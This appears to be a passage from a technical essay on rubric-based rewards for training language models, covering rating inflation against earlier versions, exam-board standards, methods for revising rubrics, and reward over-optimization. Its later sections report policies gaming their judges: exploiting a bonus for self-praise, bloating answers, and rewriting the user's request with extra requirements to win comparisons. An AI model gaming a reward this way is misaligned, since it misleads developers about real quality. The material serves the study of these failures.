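Recent versions have a different drawback because they are nearly copies of the policy. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were more lopsided than the versions' overall ratings implied, as if the rating gap were 37% larger. The effect was smaller between different sizes of one model. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, a gap of 105 points, while their results against other models implied 60.3%, or 73 points. This is probably because when two answers are mostly alike, the few remaining differences decide the vote. A policy's wins over an earlier version therefore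 tend to overstate how much it has improved against other opponents. Successive versions within one training run may be even more alike than these models, but the study didn't test them.

The remaining differences may also be matters of style. Suppose each version writes slightly longer answers than the last but is otherwise unchanged, and the judge prefers the longer answer 60% of the time. Each version then gains 70 points on its predecessor, so ten steps raise the rating by about 700 points without making the answers any better.

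Some contests between versions provide no evidence of improvement. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates agents at several points during a task, using the best result each has found so far. A later point can't lose to an earlier one from the same attempt, so the paper excludes those matches from the ratings it uses to track an agent's own progress. A policy in training can get worse, so its matches against earlier versions provide some information, but a judge biased toward whatever training has been adding will make the ratings rise steadily even if the policy isn't improving.

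Even rules don't fully protect against this narrowness. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing itself, became far stronger than any human. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat it in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered. KataGo's earlier versions had evidently not used that strategy well enough for it to learn a defense. But because rules decide who wins at Go, the weakness became clear as soon as someone exploited it, whereas a judge might never notice a weakness in a medical answer.

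A developer can check for the problem by also testing the policy against opponents that aren't its ancestors, such as models from other companies and answers by specialists, and leaving those results out of the reward. Given what Bakshi and colleagues found, a policy that gains 300 points against its earlier versions and 230 against these outsiders may be improving normally. If it gains only 20 against the outsiders, it has mostly learned to beat answers in its old style.

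## Replacing exemplars and criteria as answers improve

A rating can show that a policy has improved, but not what it should do better. Criteria and sample answers can show this until the policy's answers meet the criteria and are as good as the samples. Exam boards face a slower version of this problem every year, when they have to mark new scripts to the same standard as the old ones.

### How exam boards carry a standard forward

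Exam boards use sample scripts, called exemplar anchors, to fix what a grade means. The English regulator Ofqual described how to use them in its 2011 code of practice, which covered the exams that students take at 16 and 18. Each board kept scripts from the previous exam that had scored at a grade boundary. A committee of senior examiners compared these archive scripts with new ones from a range of marks around the likely boundary.

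Suppose the new scripts have between 58 and 66 marks and the committee is looking for the lowest A. It works down from 66 and agrees that every script deserves an A until it reaches 62, where opinions divide. It then works up from 58 and agrees that no script deserves an A until it reaches 60. The boundary should therefore lie between 59 and 63, and the chair of examiners picks a mark after also looking at the statistics.

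The statistics matter because the archive scripts are answers to different questions. Frances Good and Michael Cresswell found in 1988 that examiners don't fully allow for a paper's difficulty, so they tend to grade hard papers too harshly. Boards therefore also use students' results in earlier exams to predict how many of them should get each grade.

Replacing the archive scripts every year also risks letting errors accumulate, because each standard is then a copy of the last. If every copy has a random error of about one mark, the standard will typically have moved by four marks after 16 years. If examiners are too lenient by half a mark every year, it will have moved by eight, although no single year's change was noticeable. Since 2017, England has checked for this drift in English and maths by giving a sample of 16-year-olds a National Reference Test, whose questions stay largely the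 same from year to year.

The highest grade often has no exemplar. When England introduced GCSE grades from 9 to 1, examiners judged scripts at the boundaries for grades 7, 4 and 1, but exam boards used a kind of curve for grade 9, with a formula that set the share of students who got it. If 20% of students earned at least a 7, 17% of those students got a 9.

### When answers catch up with the exemplar

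*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and animations. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered, which serves as a fixed exemplar. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, it is as good as the professional's, or it is better.

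The automation rate is the share of projects that get either of the last two verdicts. An agent would score 100% whether it matched the professional on every project or far surpassed them. Each exemplar is also just what one experienced freelancer delivered, not the best possible work. The median time spent on a project was 11.5 hours.

This ceiling didn't matter in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so on about two projects in five, better work would no longer raise the automation rate. The benchmark also has an Elo rating, for which evaluators compare two agents' work and judge overall quality if both completed the project. An agent's rating can rise above the professional's, which is fixed at 1,000.

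Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could recognize success, because two people who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time.

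A rubric that a model writes from a reference answer has a similar ceiling, because its criteria describe what that answer contains. But a developer can have the policy answer the same question again after the standard changes, and so, unlike an exam board, doesn't have to adjust for a harder exam.

### Writing down what separates the two best answers

Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem showed why errors among the best answers matter most, use a method called refinement through differentiation. It starts with a pool of answers to one prompt and an ordinary rubric:

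1. A judge scores every answer with the current rubric.
2. A language model reads the two highest-scoring answers and looks for differences between them.
3. It turns the differences into new criteria, or makes existing ones more precise.
4. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats with the new top two.

In one of their examples, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Both answers correctly diagnose a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes and score 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds two points for saying she needs an urgent scan and one for noting other nerves may be affected. Only the first answer gets these points. After some other changes to the rubric, the first answer scores 25 out of 27 and the second 22.

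The scan is a sensible addition, but the refined rubric gives the second answer no extra credit for tracing the infection to the tear duct and explaining how it could have spread. The method breaks the tie using only the differences the model writes down.

To test the method, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several versions of the rubrics. The "weaker" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "stronger" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The first column shows how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two strong answers.

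| Source of the rubric | Agreement on strong answers | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 40.3% | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| One weaker pair | 42.2% | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
| One stronger pair | 45.8% | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
| Four stronger pairs | 49.2% | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 47.9% | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

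Using better pairs clearly helped, as did using more of them. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and determined the win rates, so part of the gain in win rate may come from the policy learning to produce answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, by five points between the first row and the last.

The stronger model's answers were also more useful as a source of criteria than as text to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy to copy two of those answers per prompt, it won 25.8% of health comparisons and 26.0% of finance comparisons. The last version of the rubrics delayed over-optimization. In longer runs, policies trained on it kept their gains for much longer than policies trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair, which peaked early and then got worse.

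### New criteria at every training step

Zhang and colleagues finish their rubrics before training starts, so the policy can still catch up with them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, lists the differences in each pair that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and merges the duplicates. The judge then uses the remaining new criteria, about eight, together with the original human-written ones.

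The original rubric always stays in place, so the policy can't earn a high reward by giving up everything the human authors asked for. Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training on the human rubrics alone. They also prove a bound on how far training with an incomplete rubric can go astray:

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

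Here $g_U$ is the direction the true reward would push the policy, $g_R$ is the direction the rubric pushes it, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the criteria the rubric leaves out. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to changes in its parameters. Adding any missing criterion lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that the existing criteria are all correct, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad one.

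In the paper's example, a rubric for the question of how to test for carbon dioxide rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the paper presents as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that remark would reward a false claim.

The instructions require o3-mini to take every new criterion from one of the two answers, not from its own knowledge. This stops it from inventing requirements, but also from adding a criterion for something both answers got wrong.

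In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) give the rubric writer more evidence. Their policy searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a model searches for material on each question and writes a permanent set of criteria from what it finds. At every training step, the rubric writer reads all the sampled reports and the search results behind them, then adds criteria that reward useful findings and penalize tricks such as copying sources word for word. Several reports together usually contain more evidence than any one of them, so the rubric writer can check facts that a single report missed.

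To keep the list short, the method drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, then keeps only the remaining criteria whose scores have the largest standard deviations. Like POW3R's weights, this favors criteria that about half the answers meet, so the method is likely to drop a criterion that only the best report meets.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before this stage of training and slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The training also rewarded searching and accurate citations, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the new criteria.

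### Replacing a saturated criterion, or splitting it

Adding criteria doesn't remove the ones that no longer distinguish between answers. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when all eight sampled answers get full marks on it. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, compares the eight answers and writes up to three replacements, each worth as many points as the criterion it replaces. The judge scores the same answers on the new criteria, and the policy learns from the revised totals. The other criteria keep their wording and scores.

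Qwen3-4B was trained to write video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained everything the request asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, while another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

On twelve fixed measures of script quality, the untrained model scored 63.7 out of 100. Training with a fixed rubric for each request raised the score to 72.0. Replacing saturated criteria raised it further, to 75.8 when the new criteria described flaws to avoid and to 74.0 when they described qualities to achieve. Criteria describing flaws may have worked better because a flaw can be fixed in many ways, while a desired quality may push all the scripts toward one solution.

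GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also graded the final scripts, but human readers mostly agreed with it. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts. The majority preferred the script from the policy with replaced criteria in 38 pairs and the script from the policy with fixed criteria in 13.

Tian and colleagues also adapted the method from *DR Tulu* to script writing, where it scored 70.4, below the fixed rubrics. This isn't a fair test of the original method, because much of its advantage came from search results, and script writing involves none.

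All these comparisons cover whole training runs with many revisions. To measure the effect of a single revision, the researchers used a second version of their method, in which all requests for the same type of video share a rubric. At the first revision, they copied the policy and continued training one copy with the old rubric and the other with the new one, using the same data in the same order. The copy with the new rubric was ahead by an average of 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20, when it led for all three types of video. The gain is small, and each type had only one pair of runs, but this is the cleanest evidence that revising a rubric improves what the policy learns next.

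*RuACT* describes a more cautious method, which splits a saturated criterion instead of discarding it. A model writes finer "child" criteria from the question and the original criterion, without seeing the policy's answers. Only children that some of the current answers meet and others don't can stay, up to a maximum of three. The original criterion and its children then share the original weight, so together they add

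$$\frac{w_j}{W}\left[(1-\lambda)\,e_j+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}e_{jk}\right]$$

to an answer's reward. Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, $W$ is the sum of the rubric's positive weights, and $e_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the original criterion and 0 otherwise. The $e_{jk}$ are the same for its $m$ children, and $\lambda$ is the share of the weight that goes to the children, which the researchers set at one half.

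The bicarbonate question can show how the two methods differ. Suppose three answers all earn the four points for explaining why only a partial correction comes first. Answer K says only that a full dose could be dangerous. Answer L names a specific harm, a fall in potassium. Answer M names the same harm and adds that treating the cause may let the body restore some bicarbonate by itself. Only K works the patient's blood values into the explanation, which is worth three points. All three meet every other criterion.

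*RuACT*'s method might split off two narrower criteria from the original, "names a specific harm" and "explains that the body may restore some bicarbonate." The original would keep two of its four points, and each new criterion would get one. The method in *RARE* might replace the original with a criterion that gives four points if the explanation has no gaps, two if one of these reasons is missing and none if both are.

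| Rubric | K | L | M | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 19 | 19 | K, then L and M tied |
| Criterion split | 20 | 18 | 19 | K, M, L |
| Criterion replaced | 18 | 17 | 19 | M, K, L |

Both methods break the tie between L and M. Splitting puts only two points at stake, so K stays ahead, while replacement puts all four at stake and moves M to the top. The right ranking depends on whether the fuller explanation matters more than the blood values, which neither method determines.

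Splitting also keeps the old requirement in the rubric. If a later answer gives no reason for the smaller dose, it loses the two points still assigned to the original criterion. A replacement that penalizes a flaw, such as a vague reason, may not lower that answer's score, because an answer with no reason doesn't have a vague one.

Training with split criteria alone raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 37.6 to 38.8, and the full method, which also teaches the policy to meet criteria that none of its answers met, raised it to 40.1. A separate test shows that a rubric must rank answers correctly as well as separate them. Splitting the criteria increased the share of answer pairs that received different rewards from 66% to 89%, and the rubric's agreement with an independent judge, counting ties as half right, rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the researchers shuffled the child criteria produced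 by splitting, the rubric separated slightly more pairs (90%), but agreement fell to 53.6%. Excluding ties, the rubric agreed with the judge about 62% of the time with the original child criteria and only about 54% with the shuffled ones.

### Who supplies the new standard

In most of these experiments, the new standard came from a model far stronger than the policy, so a company training the strongest model in the world can't get its standards this way. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote criteria for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the answers to compare.

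Specialists could write the replacement criteria. A doctor who couldn't have written either of two excellent answers may still be able to explain what makes one better, and can look up anything doubtful. The main obstacle is the number of revisions. The script-writing runs replaced criteria 3,336 times, so at ten minutes each a specialist would have needed 556 hours. Specialists could still write the criteria for a sample of prompts and check some of the criteria a model writes for the rest.

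The remaining source is the policy itself, and Chen and colleagues built a system that relies on it. One model writes both the answers and the rubrics, while a separate judge that never changes applies the rubrics. When a group of answers gets nearly equal rewards, the system checks whether the answers are also alike in wording and meaning. If they are, it skips the group. If they differ, it blames the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once enough groups have high and nearly equal rewards, training switches from answers to rubrics. Each new rubric then earns

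$$\text{reward}=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the stored difference between the two answers' scores and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the difference under the new rubric.

Suppose the old scores were 0.91 and 0.90. A new rubric earns the full reward of 1 if it puts the same answer ahead by 0.05 or more, and −1 if it puts the other answer ahead by that much. This teaches the model to write rubrics that exaggerate the old difference, even though a ranking based on a gap of 0.01 is barely better than a guess. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, and the model learns to write rubrics that favor an arbitrarily chosen answer.

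The system still did better than training with fixed-length phases on all eight tasks in the study. These included mathematics and programming, where the better answer is often obvious to the judge. The risk is greater for questions where the judge has more trouble telling which answer is better.

A standard drawn from the policy's own answers can start to follow the policy's habits. Suppose the answers to the bicarbonate question differ mainly in how many complications they list. A rubric writer compares two of them and adds the criterion "lists at least three complications." Soon every answer lists three, so the criterion no longer separates them, and the next comparison leads the writer to add "lists at least five, with their frequencies." Each new criterion separates the current answers and sounds like something a doctor might want, but none mentions the impossible base deficit, because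 no answer does. The developer would see well-spread rewards and a policy that keeps scoring higher, even though the answers are only getting longer.

Comparing the policy with outside answers makes this less likely, which may be why pairs from 16 models trained the best health policy in the study by Zhang and colleagues. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a new criterion before using it. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits the answer just enough to meet it. If a judge doesn't prefer the edited version, the criterion is unnecessary. For example, an excellent answer that lists two complications probably wouldn't improve with three more, so the test should reject a criterion that requires five, provided that the judge doesn't simply prefer longer answers.

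Reading a criterion is a poor substitute for this kind of test. The same researchers had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40% of the time from the rubrics' text alone, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric.

### Keeping the old criteria and answers

Testing criteria one at a time won't reveal slow drift, because each new one may be only slightly worse than the last. A developer therefore needs a frozen set of old criteria and old answers to score again after every revision, similar to the National Reference Test.

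Scoring new answers on the old criteria shows whether the policy has forgotten anything. Tian and colleagues did this for 1,210 criteria that they had replaced early in training, each when all eight sampled answers met it. Among new answers sampled halfway through training, 86.6% met all the old criteria for their prompt, and at the end 90.4% did. Much of the initial drop may be due to how the criteria were chosen rather than to forgetting, because all eight answers will sometimes happen to meet a criterion that answers usually but not always meet. The rise in the second half of training is more informative and suggests that the policy kept its old skills.

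The reverse check is to score the old answers with the new criteria. If specialists once ranked ten answers to the bicarbonate question, a revised rubric should still put the dangerous ones at the bottom. If it starts to favor a long, mediocre answer over a short, careful one, the standard has moved. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check to decide whether to accept a change. Every five training steps, the system scores the same set of recent answers with the current reward and with several proposed versions. It adopts a new version only if that version fixes the fault that prompted the change and does not change the scores of sound answers. But recent answers share the policy's current tendencies, so they protect less against drift than answers from before training, from other models and from specialists.

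The frozen set should be large enough to show small losses. If the share of new answers that meet the old criteria falls from 95% to 92%, a sample of 1,000 answers before and after will usually detect the drop, while with 100 it could easily be due to chance. The set should also stay out of the reward, or the policy will learn to satisfy it.

A policy's score on the old criteria can fall because its answers have improved. If the policy learns to detect the impossible base deficit, its answers will stop meeting the criterion that requires 780 mEq. A rule that automatically rejects any decline would block that improvement, so a specialist should check which criterion the new answers fail and retire it if the answers are right.

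## What happens when the grade is the training target

People who know how they will be scored adapt to the scoring. FIG relies on this when it lowers the value of a dangerous gymnastics skill so that fewer gymnasts attempt it. Students do the same with mark schemes. The *Report on the Examination* (2022) from AQA, an English exam board, covers a history paper in which 17- and 18-year-olds assess the value of historical sources. Some candidates added generic remarks about each source's tone, which the examiners called "not very effective". They noted that an answer can get full marks without mentioning tone, unless the tone clearly matters, and warned that comments on where a source came from are not an "add on" to the rest of the answer. Oxford University Press' *What can we learn from the 2019 AQA A-level History examiner reports* also lists formulaic answers to source questions among the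 main problems in 2019.

Some of this adaptation is useful. Elwood, Hopfenbeck and Baird (2015), in *Predictability in high-stakes examinations*, point out that students who know what an exam requires lose fewer marks to unfamiliar question types. But ACCS's *Report on Predictability in the Leaving Certificate*, on Ireland's school-leaving exams, found that students who studied broadly did better than those who tried to predict the topics.

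A policy gets far more practice against its examiner than a student does. An Irish student usually takes seven or eight Leaving Certificate exams. In one medical training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question on every pass, so the judge graded about a million answers. The student may also want to understand history or do well at university. Every training step changed the policy according to the judge's grades, and the only other influence on what it learned was a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

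The policy's answers vary at random, and training makes the ones that happen to score well more common, even if the policy can't predict which answers the judge will score highly.

### The winning answer is partly lucky

Suppose a policy's answers have an average true quality of 70 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The judge's score equals the true quality plus independent random noise, also with a standard deviation of 5. If the policy writes 16 answers, the top-scoring one will score 82.5 on average, but its true quality will average only about 76. It came first partly because it was good and partly because the judge happened to overrate it.

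If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, then

$$\text{real gain}=\text{apparent gain}\times\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_n$ are the standard deviations of quality and noise. When they are equal, half of the apparent gain is unreal, however many answers there are to choose from. The unreal share grows as the answers become more alike:

| Answers to choose from | Apparent gain ($\sigma_q=5$) | Real gain | Apparent gain ($\sigma_q=2$) | Real gain |
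|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 17.5 | 2.4 |

Choosing a single winner is simpler than training, but Aouad and colleagues found that the gains from optimizing a learned reward closely follow a similar model, in which someone uses noisy comparisons to pick from a series of random draws.

Noise like this exaggerates progress but doesn't reverse it, because the real gain still grows with the apparent one. It is also easy to detect by having the judge score the winning answer again with fresh noise, which gives an expected score of about 76.

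### Errors that repeat

A judge's consistent preference doesn't average out over training as random noise does. If the judge overrates answers that praise themselves, the policy can learn to praise its own answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by building known errors into the reward. They describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found one chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and the researchers tracked the ordinary rubric score separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and on instruction-following, with four biases each, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. Training on medical questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without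 an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

Policies seemed to find a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began only at step 478. Training reinforces good answers, so the features that accompany them become more common and the policy has more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. If it holds, though, policies will tend to start by exploiting the biases that look most like quality, such as a preference for thorough-looking answers, and a developer could easily mistake the result for progress.

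### True reward rises, then falls

Developers had often seen quality drop when they trained too hard on a learned reward, but measuring the drop would have taken many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the first careful measurement by using a large reward model in place of human judges and treating its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained the policy on a smaller model's scores.

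The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits the true reward in reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula implies that a policy at about 2.7 times the peak's $d$ has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and were higher.

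Gao and colleagues point out that independent noise like that in the table can't explain the fall, because true reward would then keep rising with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy every 20 steps. In medicine, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600, when every answer was hitting the length limit.

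The stronger judge can also be wrong. But if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would still have risen along with the training judge's.

### A weak judge and a strong one

A gap between two judges' scores doesn't show whether the rubric is any good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Scale AI, examines the judge and the rubric separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not affect training.

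Every 25 steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the weak judge's medical run, the panel unanimously judged nearly two thirds of the new credit to be undeserved. Before training, the same judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the policy's medical answers. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be a very misleading guide to how it will perform as a reward, because the policy's gains come disproportionately from the judge's errors.

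Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, support the panel's verdict. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it was 31.6% at the last check. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their rejected share in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The researchers had a model sort 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer merely implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

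### When the rubric is the problem

Even with the strong judge, the panel favored the final medical policy over the untrained model only when it used the rubric. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

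| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Over 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and most of the rest went to criteria that forbid something. During training, the share of rewarding criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of forbidding criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance in the rubrics is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts that an answer should include, but not all the ways in which it might be wrong, bloated or irrelevant.

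The study doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because it didn't include a policy trained on more balanced rubrics. ProRubric's results suggest that adding up the criteria also contributes to the decline.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions that named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is reasonable advice for grading medical answers, but it describes almost exactly the difference between the trained and untrained policies, so it probably made the reversal larger.

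The reversal was milder on HealthBench questions. On prompts where both sets of judges had a clear majority, those without the rubric preferred the untrained model 57% of the time. The paper links this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to criteria that forbid something. The different questions are a more likely reason, because the rubrics' balance couldn't have affected a policy that never trained on them or judges who didn't see them.

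### Credit for things that aren't there

*MetaRubric* directly tests whether a judge's credit depends on what an answer contains. The researchers took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that a particular criterion required but keep the general statements. The judge GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave credit almost as often without the required content as without the general statements.

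One such error can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose four answers to the bicarbonate question each miss something. Answer Q gives only the vague advice about "careful dosing" from the first section, but the judge credits it with explaining partial correction, worth four points:

| Answer | Points earned | Points from the judge | Advantage if graded correctly | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
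| P: omits the patient's blood values | 19 | 19 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Q: doesn't explain partial correction | 18 | 22 | −1.41 | 1.63 |
| R: doesn't call the acidosis severe | 20 | 20 | 1.41 | 0 |
| S: omits the calculation | 19 | 19 | 0 | −0.82 |

The worst answer becomes the one that training favors most, and the best one gets no encouragement at all.

In *MetaRubric*, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts as credit, so a good impression can't make up for missing content. The method also rewords unclear criteria during training, in addition to shifting weights as described earlier.

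*MetaRubric*'s full method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Without the evidence checks, the score was 1.2 points lower. These gains are modest and come from single training runs. Dr. GRPO, which changes how training uses the rewards but not how the judge awards them, reached 13.3 on the same test, though *MetaRubric*'s method did better in most of the other comparisons.

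### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues tried to make shortcuts less rewarding with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random 30–50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a prompt, so the answers' scores stay comparable. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a neat bulleted list to satisfy "well organized" then gets credit for the list only some of the time.

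Rubric Dropout slowed the decline in scores but didn't stop it. With half of the criteria removed, the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 was 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for the full rubric, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. The best scores during training hardly changed. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric.

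Their analysis suggests that this is because dropout, averaged over many steps, rewards the same things as the full rubric. It only makes the reward noisier, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which slows learning from those answers. A shortcut that satisfies many criteria at once is still rewarded.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria all reward clear organization, and each is independently removed half the time, at least one will remain 87.5% of the time. Removing them as a block lowers this to 50%. Block removal also gave better results than removing criteria one by one in both subjects and at every model size.

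### Which human practices hold up

Exams also cover only part of the syllabus, and students don't know in advance which part, so studying broadly is the safest preparation. This works because a student takes the exam once. A policy is graded on the same criteria in different combinations for hundreds of steps, and never on a criterion that the rubric's author left out. Adding new criteria would protect a rubric more than drawing new samples of the old ones.

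Gao and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate how much renewing the reward model could help. If a developer trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons several times during training, and each round starts its own curve, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one at the distance where a single reward model peaks. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and the assumption that each round starts its own curve must fail at some point, because otherwise more rounds would always help. Renewal also wouldn't reduce the part of the apparent gain that comes from selecting lucky scores.

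The timing of new criteria may matter as much as their content. *MetaRubric* trained a new policy with the final version of its rubric, and that policy scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The policy trained while the rubric was changing scored 13.0. The final rubric was adapted to the mistakes of a policy late in training, which were probably the wrong ones to emphasize at the start.

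Comparing answers directly offers less protection. It separates answers that would get equal scores, but the policy then learns to win comparisons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy's answers restated the user's request with extra requirements that they met. A history examiner would be unlikely to let a candidate rewrite the question this way, but GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as real and prefer the answer that contained them. This can also fool a judge that scores answers separately, but in a comparison it can make the other answer look worse as well.

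*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also over-optimize, and that Gao and colleagues' formula fits the results. Correcting for length didn't prevent the over-optimization.

Grading on a curve and removing the maximum score don't make the judge harder to fool. If the judge credits content that isn't there, a curve turns that credit into an advantage, as it did for answer Q, and an open-ended scale lets the policy get more of it. An overall judgment can cover what the rubric leaves out, but once it becomes the reward, the policy starts to learn that judge's preferences instead.

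Vetoes and evidence checks are more robust because they can only lower a score. Where the task allows it, a contest decided by rules or a computer is better still.

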